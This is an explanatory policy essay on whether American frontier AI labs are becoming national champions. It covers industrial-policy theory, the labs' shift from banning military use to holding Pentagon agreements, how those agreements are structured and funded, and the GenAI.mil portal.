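# Frontier AI Firms as National Champions: Defense Contracts and State Partnerships

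## What is a national champion, and why would a state want one?

A national champion is a private firm that a state singles out, supports and protects because it expects the firm to serve national aims. The term is used in industrial policy, in which governments favor particular industries, and it has mostly been applied to firms in steel, aircraft, telecommunications and computers. More recently, writers have applied it to the American companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence. The US military buys their models, the White House has hosted announcements of their data centers, and their executives lobby over who may buy advanced chips.

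Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A general-purpose model learns from vast quantities of text and other data, and the same model can write software, draft a letter or summarize an intelligence report. Soldiers and office workers therefore want much the same product, so a lab can try to earn its income from office workers alone.

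Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity that labs use to train and run these models. In a 2024 paper for a policy research group at Vanderbilt University, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, Sitaraman and Pascal divide the industry into four layers, from bottom to top: hardware, cloud infrastructure, data and models, and applications. They counted one maker of the graphics processors used to train models, three large cloud providers, and a handful of labs, each part of a big technology company or affiliated with one.

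Federal money paid for the development of many earlier military technologies, but commercial companies fund most AI development, for civilian uses, as Bowne (2023) points out in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*. So when the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) made awards to frontier labs in 2025, it was one of their many customers. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they thought the Pentagon an attractive customer despite its contracting rules.

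### What separates a champion from other firms

In *Industrial Policy for National Champions*, a collection of economic studies, Falck, Gollier and Woessmann define champions as firms that receive government support for both political and economic reasons. The political reasons largely distinguish champions from other firms that receive government support. For example, when a city gives a factory a tax break to create jobs, its reason is economic, and the factory is not called a champion.

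*Big Business and the State* (1974), edited by Raymond Vernon, examines what the state expects in return. According to Franko's review, the book found that Western European governments in the 1960s often used large companies as though they were agencies of the state. France later made this a strategy. *The Industrial Champion* (2016), a conference paper on French industry, reports that officials under President Georges Pompidou set out to turn a leading French firm into a global player with full state support.

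Champions resemble several other kinds of firm. An ordinary contractor delivers what the contract specifies, takes its money and may lose the next competition to someone cheaper, and the government has no particular stake in whether it survives. A state-owned company takes orders from its owner, who has no need to coax it with favors. France recently acquired one: on March 31, 2026, as *Reborn as a state-owned tech champion* (2026) reports, the French state completed its takeover of the computer maker Bull from the struggling Atos group. (The article's title is a fair sample of how loosely people use the word.)

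A national champion most closely resembles a regulated utility, which may also dominate its market with the government's consent. Sitaraman and Pascal describe an American tradition of regulating industries that tend toward a few dominant providers. The law can require a provider to serve all customers without favoritism, or bar it from competing with its own customers, as it barred railroads from owning the companies whose coal they carried. Unlike a utility, which owes these duties to the people who depend on it, a champion owes its service to the state, and the state has a motive to relax such duties to keep the firm strong.

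Five marks follow from these definitions and contrasts.

| Mark | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Selection | The government names the firm, or picks it without open competition, and passes over others able to do the same work |
| Support | The firm gets money, land, power, credit or guaranteed purchases on terms its competitors cannot get |
| Protection from rivals | A tariff, a ban, a purchasing rule or lenient antitrust enforcement costs a rival business it would otherwise have won |
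| Service to state aims | The firm takes on work, or gives up sales, for reasons of state policy that profit alone would not justify |
| A state say in the firm's decisions | Officials change or block a particular decision through shares, a board seat, a veto or a license condition |

Many large companies show one or two of these marks. The last mark requires a particular decision that officials altered, because every firm obeys tax and safety law. Support also has to reach the firm, not just its industry. A subsidy open to every chipmaker doesn't create a champion unless only one chipmaker can claim it.

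### Boeing, Airbus and a subsidy of 10

In the 1980s, James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed that a country can sometimes gain by favoring its own firms. This was an exception to the standard view among economists since David Ricardo's *Principles of Political Economy* (1817), that trade benefits a country whether or not other countries play fair. The exception applies to industries with so few sellers that some of them earn more than a normal return on their capital. If government support can determine which firm earns those excess profits, one country can gain them at another's expense. Economists call this strategic trade policy, and *Is Free Trade Passé?* (Krugman 1987) illustrates it with a simple game between two aircraft makers.

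Suppose Boeing and Airbus can each build a 150-seat airliner, and neither America nor Europe has any demand for it. Every sale is then an export, so each side's only interest is its own firm's profit. The market has room for only one maker, so if both build the plane, both lose money.

| Boeing | Airbus | Profits without a subsidy | Profits if Europe pays Airbus 10 to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| builds | builds | Boeing −5, Airbus −5 | Boeing −5, Airbus 5 |
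| builds | stays out | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 | Boeing 100, Airbus 0 |
| stays out | builds | Boeing 0, Airbus 100 | Boeing 0, Airbus 110 |
| stays out | stays out | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 | Boeing 0, Airbus 0 |

Krugman assumes that Boeing can commit to building before Airbus decides. Without a subsidy, Airbus would then lose 5 by building, so it stays out and Boeing earns 100. Now suppose that before Boeing commits, Europe promises Airbus a subsidy of 10 if it builds, whatever Boeing does. Airbus would then earn 5 by building if Boeing also builds, 110 by building if Boeing stays out, and nothing by staying out itself. Boeing therefore knows that Airbus will build. Boeing would lose 5 by building too, so it stays out. Airbus earns 110, of which 10 comes from European taxpayers and 100 is profit that would otherwise have gone to America.

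Protection can also deter a foreign firm from entering. Where a home market exists, reserving it for the home firm raises that firm's profits and lowers the foreign firm's.

The policy backfires, though, if Boeing has lower costs than European officials believe and would earn 5 even with both firms in the market. Boeing then builds regardless. Airbus, with its subsidy, also builds and reports a profit of 5, but the subsidy cost taxpayers 10, so Europe is 5 worse off than if it had done nothing. Macmillan's *High-Technology Export Subsidies*, a textbook treatment of the same game, gives the general rule that a subsidy is a good idea only if it generates more profit than it costs.

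Officials rarely know these numbers. Krugman pointed out that economists had no reliable models of how firms in such markets behave, and that the right policy can reverse depending on that behavior. Jonathan Eaton and Gene Grossman had shown that where an export subsidy is the best policy for two firms competing on quantity, an export tax becomes the best policy if they compete on price. Even the size of the subsidy can be uncertain. Klepper's chapter on the real Airbus for the National Bureau of Economic Research describes an exchange-rate guarantee for its German partner. Aircraft sell in dollars, so the cost of the guarantee depended on the exchange rate. With the dollar below 1.80 marks, Klepper expected it to cost about 240 million marks in 1990.

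If the American government also promises Boeing 10, both firms build and each makes a profit of 5, but each country is 5 poorer after subtracting the 10 its taxpayers paid. With these numbers, a government that sees its rival has already committed should not subsidize its own firm, because breaking even is better than losing 5. The danger is that both governments commit before either knows what the other has done.

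Intervention can do more harm in some industries than in others. Krugman's example was European telecommunications equipment, where each country tried to be largely self-sufficient and none reached the scale that supplying all of Europe would have allowed. He thought the countries were arguably in a prisoners' dilemma, in which each prefers intervening to being the only one that does not, though all would be better off if nobody did. *Strategic Trade Policy* (2008), a Palgrave reference entry, gives this dilemma as the reason trade agreements that restrict such interventions are so important in the theory.

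Krugman also objected that a favored industry bids up the price of labor and materials for every other industry, and that interest groups gain control of the policy. He further argued that if the market can support four or five firms instead of one, new entrants compete away the excess profit, and the subsidy passes to foreign customers as lower prices.

Entry matters for frontier AI because, as long as several American labs compete hard with each other, a subsidy to all of them may go largely to their users, at home and abroad. The assumption that nobody at home buys the product also fails. Americans buy a great deal of AI, so they would pay part of a champion's excess profits.

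Governments have another economic reason to want a champion, which does not depend on excess profits. Firms that invest in research rarely capture all the benefit, because competitors learn by taking their products apart, so a state may want the research done on its own soil. Krugman accepted this argument but noted that it justifies favoring home firms only where the knowledge stays within the country, which is most likely when it spreads by personal contact, as in Silicon Valley. In *Subsidizing National Champions*, Aubert, Falck and Heblich (2008) built a simple model in which such local benefits can justify subsidizing young innovative firms or sheltering mature firms from competition. They added that politicians with their own aims may not choose the cases where support is efficient.

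Krugman concluded that free trade was still a sensible rule of thumb, though theory no longer always recommended it. In another essay he complained that people who write about trade as a kind of war use the strategic theory "as a source of support, not of illumination." But a government that actually expects a conflict may want a domestic supplier at almost any price, for fear that a foreign one will fail it, and the payoff table does not include that motive.

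### France's Plan Calcul

That motive was strong in French computer policy in the 1960s. In May 1964, the French authorities approved a rescue of Bull, the country's struggling leading computer maker, that brought in the American company General Electric. According to Bull's own company history, the takeover left France with almost no computer industry of its own. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle's government launched Plan Calcul, a program to preserve a national industry, meet defense needs and secure technological independence from the United States. To carry it out, de Gaulle "hastily assembled" a new firm, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), according to *Bull SA*, an encyclopedia's history of Bull.

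CII had all five marks. The government formed it and gave it the leading role, financed it, steered public buyers toward its computers, relied on it for defense, and controlled 24 percent of it.

CII had trouble winning customers who were free to choose their supplier. *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions*, a paper on the computer users of the period, reports that the three largest commercial banks never acquired a CII machine and gave most of their data processing to IBM. Even within the state, the atomic energy authority and the national computing center for scientific research insisted on the most powerful machines available, whoever made them, and left CII's weaker ones to regional universities. IBM's French subsidiary presented itself as a good corporate citizen and had supporters inside the administration.

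*Plan Calcul* (2022), a history that draws on the program's archives, reports that the government had wanted a normal industrial business rather than an arsenal, meaning an industry that the state itself finances, runs and buys from. But the government became the program's source of funds, its entrepreneur and its client. By 1974 Bull, by then a subsidiary of another American company, Honeywell, held 17.3 percent of the French market, behind IBM but well ahead of CII. After nearly nine years, Time reported, France gave up and approved the merger of CII with Honeywell Bull. The merger took effect in 1976.

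Some national champions did succeed. Vernon's volume reports better results in aluminum and automobiles, where national policies had nurtured companies that could withstand foreign competition and that served national goals in return. But as these companies grew strong they expanded abroad, and some began to respond more to world markets than to their home governments. Franko sums up the book as describing a "double failure," in which governments blocked the integration of European industry without gaining national control in exchange. He thought its tone too gloomy, since government and business had been far more entangled before 1945. Still, the pattern is awkward for any state that wants a champion, because as a firm outgrows its need for constant support, it also has less reason to do what the government wants.

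### One strong firm or several competing ones

Unlike CII, American AI companies sell products that customers want, and the dispute is over how much power a few of them should have. Sitaraman and Pascal argue that relying on "unregulated" champions weakens national security. By "unregulated" they mean free of rules on market structure, such as limits on what a dominant firm may own, though the firms are still subject to ordinary tax and workplace law. The two were responding to the view that America needs its biggest technology companies to stay ahead of China, and that restraining them helps China. They found this view common in Washington and Silicon Valley, and attribute it to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, among others.

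Their main worry is dependence. A government with only one supplier has to accept its prices and conditions, a problem known as lock-in, and the supplier's owner may withhold the product over a political disagreement. They cite Elon Musk, who acknowledged withholding his Starlink satellite service to thwart a Ukrainian attack. A supplier can also fail without intending any harm, and the 2024 outage at the security company CrowdStrike and the hack of Microsoft's government clients showed how far such a failure can spread.

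Critics also doubt that the companies' interests match the country's. Most big technology companies operate in China, depend on it to make their hardware or have tried to enter its market. A firm that answers to shareholders will argue for whatever benefits them.

Their remaining argument, that dominant firms stop innovating and stifle those who might overtake them, is weaker for AI than for older technology markets. Their evidence is mostly about companies like Google and Amazon, which faced antitrust suits over search, advertising and retail. But frontier labs were competing with one another when the paper appeared, so the argument is a forecast of what they would do if that competition ended, and it may well be right.

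They propose "public AI," which has two parts. The government would own and run some data centers and models itself, so that it always had an alternative to private ones. It would also apply utility-style rules to the private industry, such as keeping chipmakers, cloud providers and model developers separate and requiring companies to serve all customers on equal terms.

The obvious reply is that training a frontier model takes so much compute that only very large firms, or firms with very large backers, can pay for it. Sitaraman and Pascal themselves write that only a few companies in the world can bear the capital cost of cloud infrastructure at scale. The public efforts they cite fall short of that scale. The Department of Energy's AI initiative had a budget request of $455 million, and they were unsure that it was enough. The National AI Research Resource, a federal pilot that gives researchers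 access to computing, relied on the dominant AI firms to contribute some of it. Separating the cloud companies from the labs could make compute even harder to pay for, for a lab that depends on a cloud company for funding. Some security analysts also object to breakups, including James Andrew Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The paper quotes him calling the breakup of big technology firms an experiment not to try in the middle of a conflict with China.

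This argument is a good reply to anyone who expects a small federal program to match the labs. It is much weaker against regulation, because a firm can be large enough to pay for frontier training and still be regulated. Defenders of big firms often cite AT&T, the old American telephone monopoly, whose Bell Labs was famously inventive. Sitaraman and Pascal answer that AT&T was heavily regulated, had to meet public-service obligations at regulated rates, and paid for the laboratory with its regulated profits. They note that others, including the law professor Tim Wu, think competition would have produced more innovation.

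The government's options depend largely on how many such firms the market can sustain. If it can sustain only one, the industry looks like Krugman's aircraft market, and the government must either accept its dependence on the champion or regulate it as a utility. If the market can sustain four or five, the Pentagon can make them compete for its business even though none of them is small, provided that it can easily move its work from one model to another.

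The Biden administration said it did not want national champions. In a speech at the Brookings Institution in April 2023, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, described an industrial strategy of long-term public investment in vital sectors, "not picking winners and losers." In *A Modern Industrial Strategy for AI?*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, Kak and West read the speech as a deliberate attempt to separate the national interest from the interests of the largest American companies. They thought it significant that a national security official gave the speech, because people in national security often defend concentrated industry as a strategic asset. By their account, the speech also departed from the practice of administrations since Clinton's, which had promoted American technology firms abroad and regulated them lightly at home.

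Kak and West argue that the administration's AI policy did not follow the speech in practice. Its main measures were the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes chip manufacturing in the United States, and the National AI Research Resource. Both put public money into highly concentrated markets without changing their structure. Federal agencies had meanwhile become large customers, spending an estimated $3.3 billion on AI-related contracts in 2022.

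By the five marks, the administration had not chosen a champion, because it offered support to an industry without selecting a firm. But Kak and West doubted that a strategy built around workers and small businesses could work in an industry where a handful of companies held so much of the capital and talent. Support for American AI would mostly reach those companies, whatever officials had said about picking winners.

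## How did labs that barred military work come to hold Pentagon contracts?

In 2017 the Pentagon launched Project Maven, a pilot in which Google and others, including the data-analysis company Palantir, built software to pick out people and objects in drone and satellite footage. Many Google employees objected, writing in a letter that the company "should not be in the business of war" (quoted in *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Business Law Today, 2026). They asked Google to cancel the work and adopt a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

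Google conceded part of this in June 2018, when it said it would not renew the Maven contract and published its AI Principles. These ruled out weapons, other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training, and it did. In 2022 the Pentagon gave Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud-computing contract, which *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) values at up to $9 billion.

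Maven continued without Google. Toh and Ayoub report for the Brennan Center for Justice that the military has used it to identify targets for strikes in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. The military plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 on the Maven Smart System, which commanders use to view a battlefield and choose targets. Anyone inside a lab who argued that refusing military work would only hand it to another company now had a good example.

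### How the other rules changed

OpenAI's ban was broader than Google's. Until January 2024 its terms of service forbade any "military and warfare" use, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. OpenAI then deleted the phrase and kept a narrower rule against using its models to develop or use weapons. That rule was still in force in June 2025, according to an OpenAI official in Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). The change allowed the military to use OpenAI's models for other purposes, so an officer could now ask ChatGPT to summarize a procurement regulation, but not to help design a missile. Much military work falls between those two examples, and the new rule left OpenAI to decide, case by case, what counted as weapons work.

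Two more companies, Meta and Anthropic, opened their models to defense work in November 2024. Meta, which publishes its Llama models for anyone to download, made an exception to its ban on military use for American defense agencies and their contractors. Anthropic formed a partnership with Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to supply its Claude models to defense and intelligence agencies. *OpenAI given $200 million contract with Department of Defense* (Rock-Torcivia, 2025) mentions this partnership alongside Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that followed in June 2025. Anthropic already had some federal experience, as it said in July 2025 that its first federal deployments had begun more than a year earlier. The partnership helped it reach defense users quickly because Palantir and Amazon already ran systems that the military used.

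In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a defense company that sells drones, munitions and surveillance towers. The companies said they would deploy advanced AI for "national security missions," according to Newsio's *OpenAI wins $200 million U.S. defense contract* (2025). In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in a statement that also called for democracies to lead in AI.

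The changes after Google's first pledge all came within about 13 months, while the military's attitude was also changing. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the Pentagon set up Task Force Lima in mid-2023 to assess whether models like it were reliable and useful enough for military work. After almost 18 months of study, the task force in effect approved the technology in December 2024, with extensive precautions. Plenty of doubt remained inside the services, and in the fall of 2024 the Marine Corps told its people to "distrust and verify all outputs prior to use." But a lab deciding on its rules in late 2024 could see that the Pentagon, a large customer, was getting ready to buy.

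Timing alone can't distinguish that motive from others, such as fear of losing ground to a competitor or a sincere change of mind about defense work. In his survey, Bowne counted contract law and procurement practice among the largest obstacles keeping commercial AI firms away from the Pentagon. If he is right, many firms were willing to sell but were put off by the paperwork, and the Maven letter gave a misleading picture of the industry. But his sample was much broader than the frontier labs, and he finished the survey before any of the changes of 2024.

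### People who crossed over

In June 2024 OpenAI appointed to its board Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since said publicly that he wants the company to do national security work.

A year later the Army went further and commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new detachment of the Army Reserve: Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, and executives from Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, a younger AI company. Their job is to help guide the Army's AI strategy and advise soldiers on using the technology. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with private companies. Toh and Ayoub argue that the executives' advice could still lead the Army to buy more of what their employers sell, and this seems right. An officer who persuades a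 general that every headquarters needs a language model helps all the companies that make one, including his own, even if he has no role in contracting.

Others moved into permanent posts. In September 2025 the Senate confirmed Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, as undersecretary of the Army, overseeing the service's business operations and acquisition strategy. He promised to give up his remaining Anduril stock and to stay out of most matters affecting the company. *Perilous Surrender*, a critical newsletter essay from Savage Minds, notes that Joe Larson moved in the opposite direction, from a senior Pentagon job to a vice presidency at OpenAI.

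The practice is older than the frontier labs. Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to advance American leadership in the field. Congress wrote more than 100 of the commission's recommendations into law in 2021. These moves meant that by mid-2025 the labs employed people who knew how the Pentagon buys, and some of the people advising the Pentagon on what to buy came from companies that had products to sell. None of the moves proves that anyone steered business to a friend.

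### The awards of July 2025

OpenAI won its first direct Pentagon contract on June 16, 2025. On July 14, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each of the four contracts had a ceiling of $200 million. The office wanted the companies to build "agentic AI workflows," in which a model carries out a multi-step task with little supervision, for uses ranging from intelligence to office administration. The third recipient in the official notice, the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), is AIQ Phase LLC, which by elimination must be xAI.

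Anthropic proposed to adjust its models using the Pentagon's data, and Google offered its chips and cloud systems, including ones cut off from the internet for secret work, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*. xAI used the occasion to launch "Grok for Government" and made its products available to every federal agency through the government's general purchasing schedule.

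All four awards are other transaction agreements, which are government prototype contracts exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. Congress created these agreements as a pilot in 1989 to bring in partners, such as universities, that did not normally work for the military. Under an ordinary contract, the government usually specifies what it wants, and a supplier that faces too little price competition must certify its costs under the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962. If the figures are wrong, the government can claim money back. Under an other transaction agreement, the two sides negotiate most terms, including who owns the resulting technology, and the rules on certified costs do not apply. The 2025 awards are for a "fixed amount," so the government pays agreed sums instead of reimbursing whatever the work costs. If a prototype succeeds and the original award was competitive, the law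 also lets the Pentagon give the same company a production contract without a new competition.

This last feature gives a small prototype award much of its value. A company with one is competing for a place inside the Pentagon, and large orders may follow.

The flexibility suits AI companies because a lab may release a new model every few months, and a specification fixed at the start of a contract would soon describe an obsolete product. Bowne found that commercial firms prefer contracts that are collaborative, negotiated and quick to award, with room to revise the product during the work. He recommended other transaction agreements as the best existing way to provide this.

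Toh and Ayoub object that the same freedom removes protections against overcharging, and that letting companies keep the intellectual property can raise costs later. They also doubt that these agreements still serve the purpose Congress intended. Spending under them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office, and most of it went to the big traditional defense companies. The legal definition of a "nontraditional" contractor is so wide that these companies often qualify. HigherGov, a commercial database of government contracts, lists Google's award (*HQ08832590013*) as having significant nontraditional participation, even though Google is one of the largest companies in the world and already held a share of the Pentagon's cloud contract.

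### Why the ceiling is not the payment

Most news reports on the awards led with the ceiling of $200 million per company, or $800 million for all four. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement. The government owes a company money only after it obligates, or legally commits, the funds. At the time of award, it obligated $1,999,998 to each company, about 1 percent of the ceiling. The rest depends on options that the Pentagon may decline to use, as Breaking Defense (2025) warned at the time.

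OpenAI's entry in the same database, last updated on March 31, 2026, still showed total obligations of $2.0 million. Amendments had moved the award's end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised its potential value by one dollar, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*. The other three agreements run to July 2027, although the official notice had estimated completion in July 2026. Their entries date from August 2025, too early to show much. By March 2026, OpenAI had more money committed to it under a smaller agreement than under this one. US Cyber Command obligated $3.5 million under the smaller agreement in October 2025 for training on AI platforms, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*.

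These public records may miss classified spending, and they leave out what the military pays for the same models through another company's contract. Microsoft, for instance, already supplied OpenAI's models to agencies through its Azure cloud, which had approval for the highest level of classified work. The true total is probably above $2 million, though nothing public suggests it is anywhere near $200 million.

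Such gaps are common in federal AI contracts, and they have grown. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* found that agencies had obligated $261 million in 2022, about 74% of the $355 million in potential awards. For 2026 the figures were $7.2 billion and $91.8 billion, or about 8%. Part of the change reflects longer contracts, since a ceiling covers all the years ahead. But adding up ceilings to measure what AI companies earn from the government now gives a total about 13 times too high.

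### What the companies and the Pentagon promised each other

The announcements contained few details. More came out in September 2026, when The Intercept reported on over 400 pages of contract documents that it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act, together with a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The pages cover all four agreements and some later amendments, with heavy redactions. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over its use of copyrighted articles, which it discloses.)

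The stated purpose was to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making." The intended uses included logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting." In all four contracts, the Pentagon also said it hoped for "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

Much of the paperwork concerns the exchange of information between the Pentagon and the labs. The Pentagon could give the labs briefings on its missions and the threats it faced, test datasets drawn from military tasks, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the labs would supply their best models, report on how those models performed, forecast where the technology was going, and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. Under its agreement, Google would inform the Pentagon about the AI techniques of America's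 adversaries and lead seminars on "responsible AI." Engineers and policy staff from all four labs would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis.

Ordinary suppliers seldom get to help write the plan that determines what a customer will buy. For a lab, seeing the Pentagon's future AI plans and being asked to improve them could be worth far more than $2 million. The Pentagon also has a reasonable motive for asking, because it does not build frontier models and the people who understand them best mostly work for the companies that do.

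The provisions on risk show the same dependence. The labs agreed to carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict what dangers future models might pose, so that the Pentagon would not be surprised. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this a conflict of interest. She told The Intercept that the labs' forecasts so far had been light on evidence and leaned toward risks that flatter the companies, such as an AI arms race or human extinction. She wanted independent assessments instead.

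Her first point is hard to dispute, because a company forecasting the risks of its own product has a reason to play down any that would lose it a sale. Her second is a weaker reason to leave the labs out, because a lab's developers see an unreleased model before anyone else does. The Pentagon would do best to take the labs' forecasts and check them, but it has been losing the ability to check. Toh and Ayoub cite a 2022 review by one of the Pentagon's technology units, which found that the department lacked the staff and tools to assess whether suppliers followed its AI principles and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor." Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since halved the staff of the office that oversees testing of major weapons.

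Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge who studies AI in war, drew a harsher conclusion from the documents. She pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic spoke in 2026 of firm limits on autonomous weapons, long after signing contracts that mentioned "autonomous systems" for the military. But that term can also cover unarmed systems, such as a drone that flies a supply route by itself or perhaps a program that sorts intelligence reports. The unredacted text does not show which kind the parties meant. It does support her more modest claim that the labs were more closely involved in military AI development than outsiders had understood.

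That involvement deepened with an amendment dated February 27, 2026, which provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at the combatant commands that run operations around the world. The government blacked out all of the amendment's section headed "System Oversight." The papers released for Google and xAI contain no such section, but the government has not yet produced their equivalent agreements for classified networks.

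### The clause on "minimal refusal rates"

Developers train their models to decline certain requests. When The Intercept asked the consumer version of ChatGPT to rank targets for drone strikes, it refused. A military user may find such refusals a serious defect, and one document in the released papers shows that the Pentagon sought to reduce them. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that the document lists testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models" among OpenAI's tasks, and defines them as models for national security that "have minimal refusal rates."

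OpenAI says it never agreed to this. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the document was an early Pentagon draft, that OpenAI rejected the language, and that the final contract does not contain it. A Pentagon spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase appears in no active contract between the department and OpenAI.

There are reasons for doubt. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the pages it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, 2026, records that OpenAI agreed to an expanded version with the same version number as the disputed document. When asked, the Justice Department lawyer handling the case first confirmed to The Intercept that the disputed document was the signed version. Hours later the lawyer told The Intercept to disregard this, and days afterward said that the document was not the final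 text and that the correct one would follow at an unspecified time.

A mistake by the office that releases records would explain most of this, since two drafts of one amendment can easily carry the same number. The February 27 amendment has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government redacted everything under it, so outsiders cannot compare the two. Publishing that passage would probably settle the matter. OpenAI concedes in its account that the Pentagon asked for models that seldom refuse. Khlaaf thinks the phrase means few safeguards or none. It could also mean a model that answers an intelligence analyst's questions about explosives but still declines other requests, because "minimal" is not defined by a number and the released text does not list the requests it covers.

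### GenAI.mil and the classified networks

Most people in the Pentagon encounter these models in a more routine setting, through GenAI.mil. The department opened this website in December 2025 to give more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial AI models. It started with Google's Gemini. Officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow, but Claude was never added because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on its use.

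ChatGPT and Grok did not join Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal until August 31, 2026. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes the delay to months of security testing. All three models are now approved for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). People mainly use the models at that level to write and sort documents. OpenAI's version supports planning, policy, logistics and administrative work, including filling in travel forms.

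Use grew quickly, on the Pentagon's own counts.

| Date in 2026 | Users of GenAI.mil | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| May 1 | 1.3 million since launch | Pentagon announcement |
| June 20 | 1.5 million | Hale |
| July 2 | almost 1.7 million | Kelley |
| September 24 | more than 2 million in a single week | Graham |

The last figure, from *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), is the most impressive, because a weekly count leaves out people who tried the site once and gave up. The July total comes from *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). None of the counts measures whether the work got better. Officials have boasted of using the site to produce reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026).

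At a conference in November 2026, Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon AI task force, said that his team and soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had built an AI agent that cut one cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15. He said another tool cut a reporting process for the soccer World Cup from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Both figures, reported in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, are Hetrick's own account of his successes, and his team builds with several systems besides GenAI.mil.

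Classified work was a separate market, and until early 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. On May 1, after Anthropic's exclusion, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmaker Nvidia, the startup Reflection AI, and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The agreements cover secret and top-secret networks. Newer suppliers told reporters that the military had cut the time needed to bring a company onto such networks from 18 months or more to under three months, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*.

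The Pentagon said that it wanted to avoid "vendor lock," the dependence on one supplier that Sitaraman and Pascal warned of. Signing seven companies makes sense for that purpose but not for creating a national champion, and the same is true of the four equal awards in 2025, which the contract records list as competitive. At least one choice, Reflection AI, invites questions. It was much less well known than the other companies, and one of its backers is 1789 Capital, a venture firm in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. No public evidence shows that this connection affected the decision.

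The May agreements allow "lawful operational use," according to Valinsky in *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*. This is a form of what the Pentagon calls "any lawful use," which lets the military use a model for anything the law permits, without further limits set by the supplier. Eight years earlier, Google had published a list of things it would not build, which included weapons without regard to whether they were lawful. Under a lawful-use term, the limits come from statutes, treaties and Pentagon directives, and the Pentagon can rewrite its directives.

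OpenAI maintains that its agreement still rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept reads the agreement as ultimately permitting whatever the government considers legal. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million competition for software that directs swarms of drones on a commander's orders. One successful entry, led by the company Applied Intuition, plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into machine-readable instructions. The published limits don't make clear whether this use is allowed. OpenAI could say that its model only translates an order given by a person, while a critic could say that the model directs the swarm because the drones act on its translation.

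### What the money cannot explain

If the Pentagon spent the full $200 million on each company over two years, each would receive $100 million a year. That would be about 0.5 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue for 2025, which its finance chief put at over $20 billion, and 1.1 percent of Anthropic's, which was about $9 billion at the end of that year. For Google, whose parent company took in $350 billion in 2024, it would be about 0.03 percent. The $2 million that the government had actually committed is about 0.01 percent of OpenAI's revenue. These shares have since shrunk because the labs have kept growing.

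OpenAI would barely notice the loss of this contract, but a traditional defense company like Lockheed Martin could not survive without the government. Lockheed's annual report for 2024 attributes 73 percent of its sales to the US government. In the procurement data that Toh and Ayoub analyzed, Lockheed had $76 billion in defense contracts in fiscal 2025, while Palantir had $903 million and Anduril had $912 million. Even a lab that drew its full ceiling would earn only about a ninth of what either Palantir or Anduril does.

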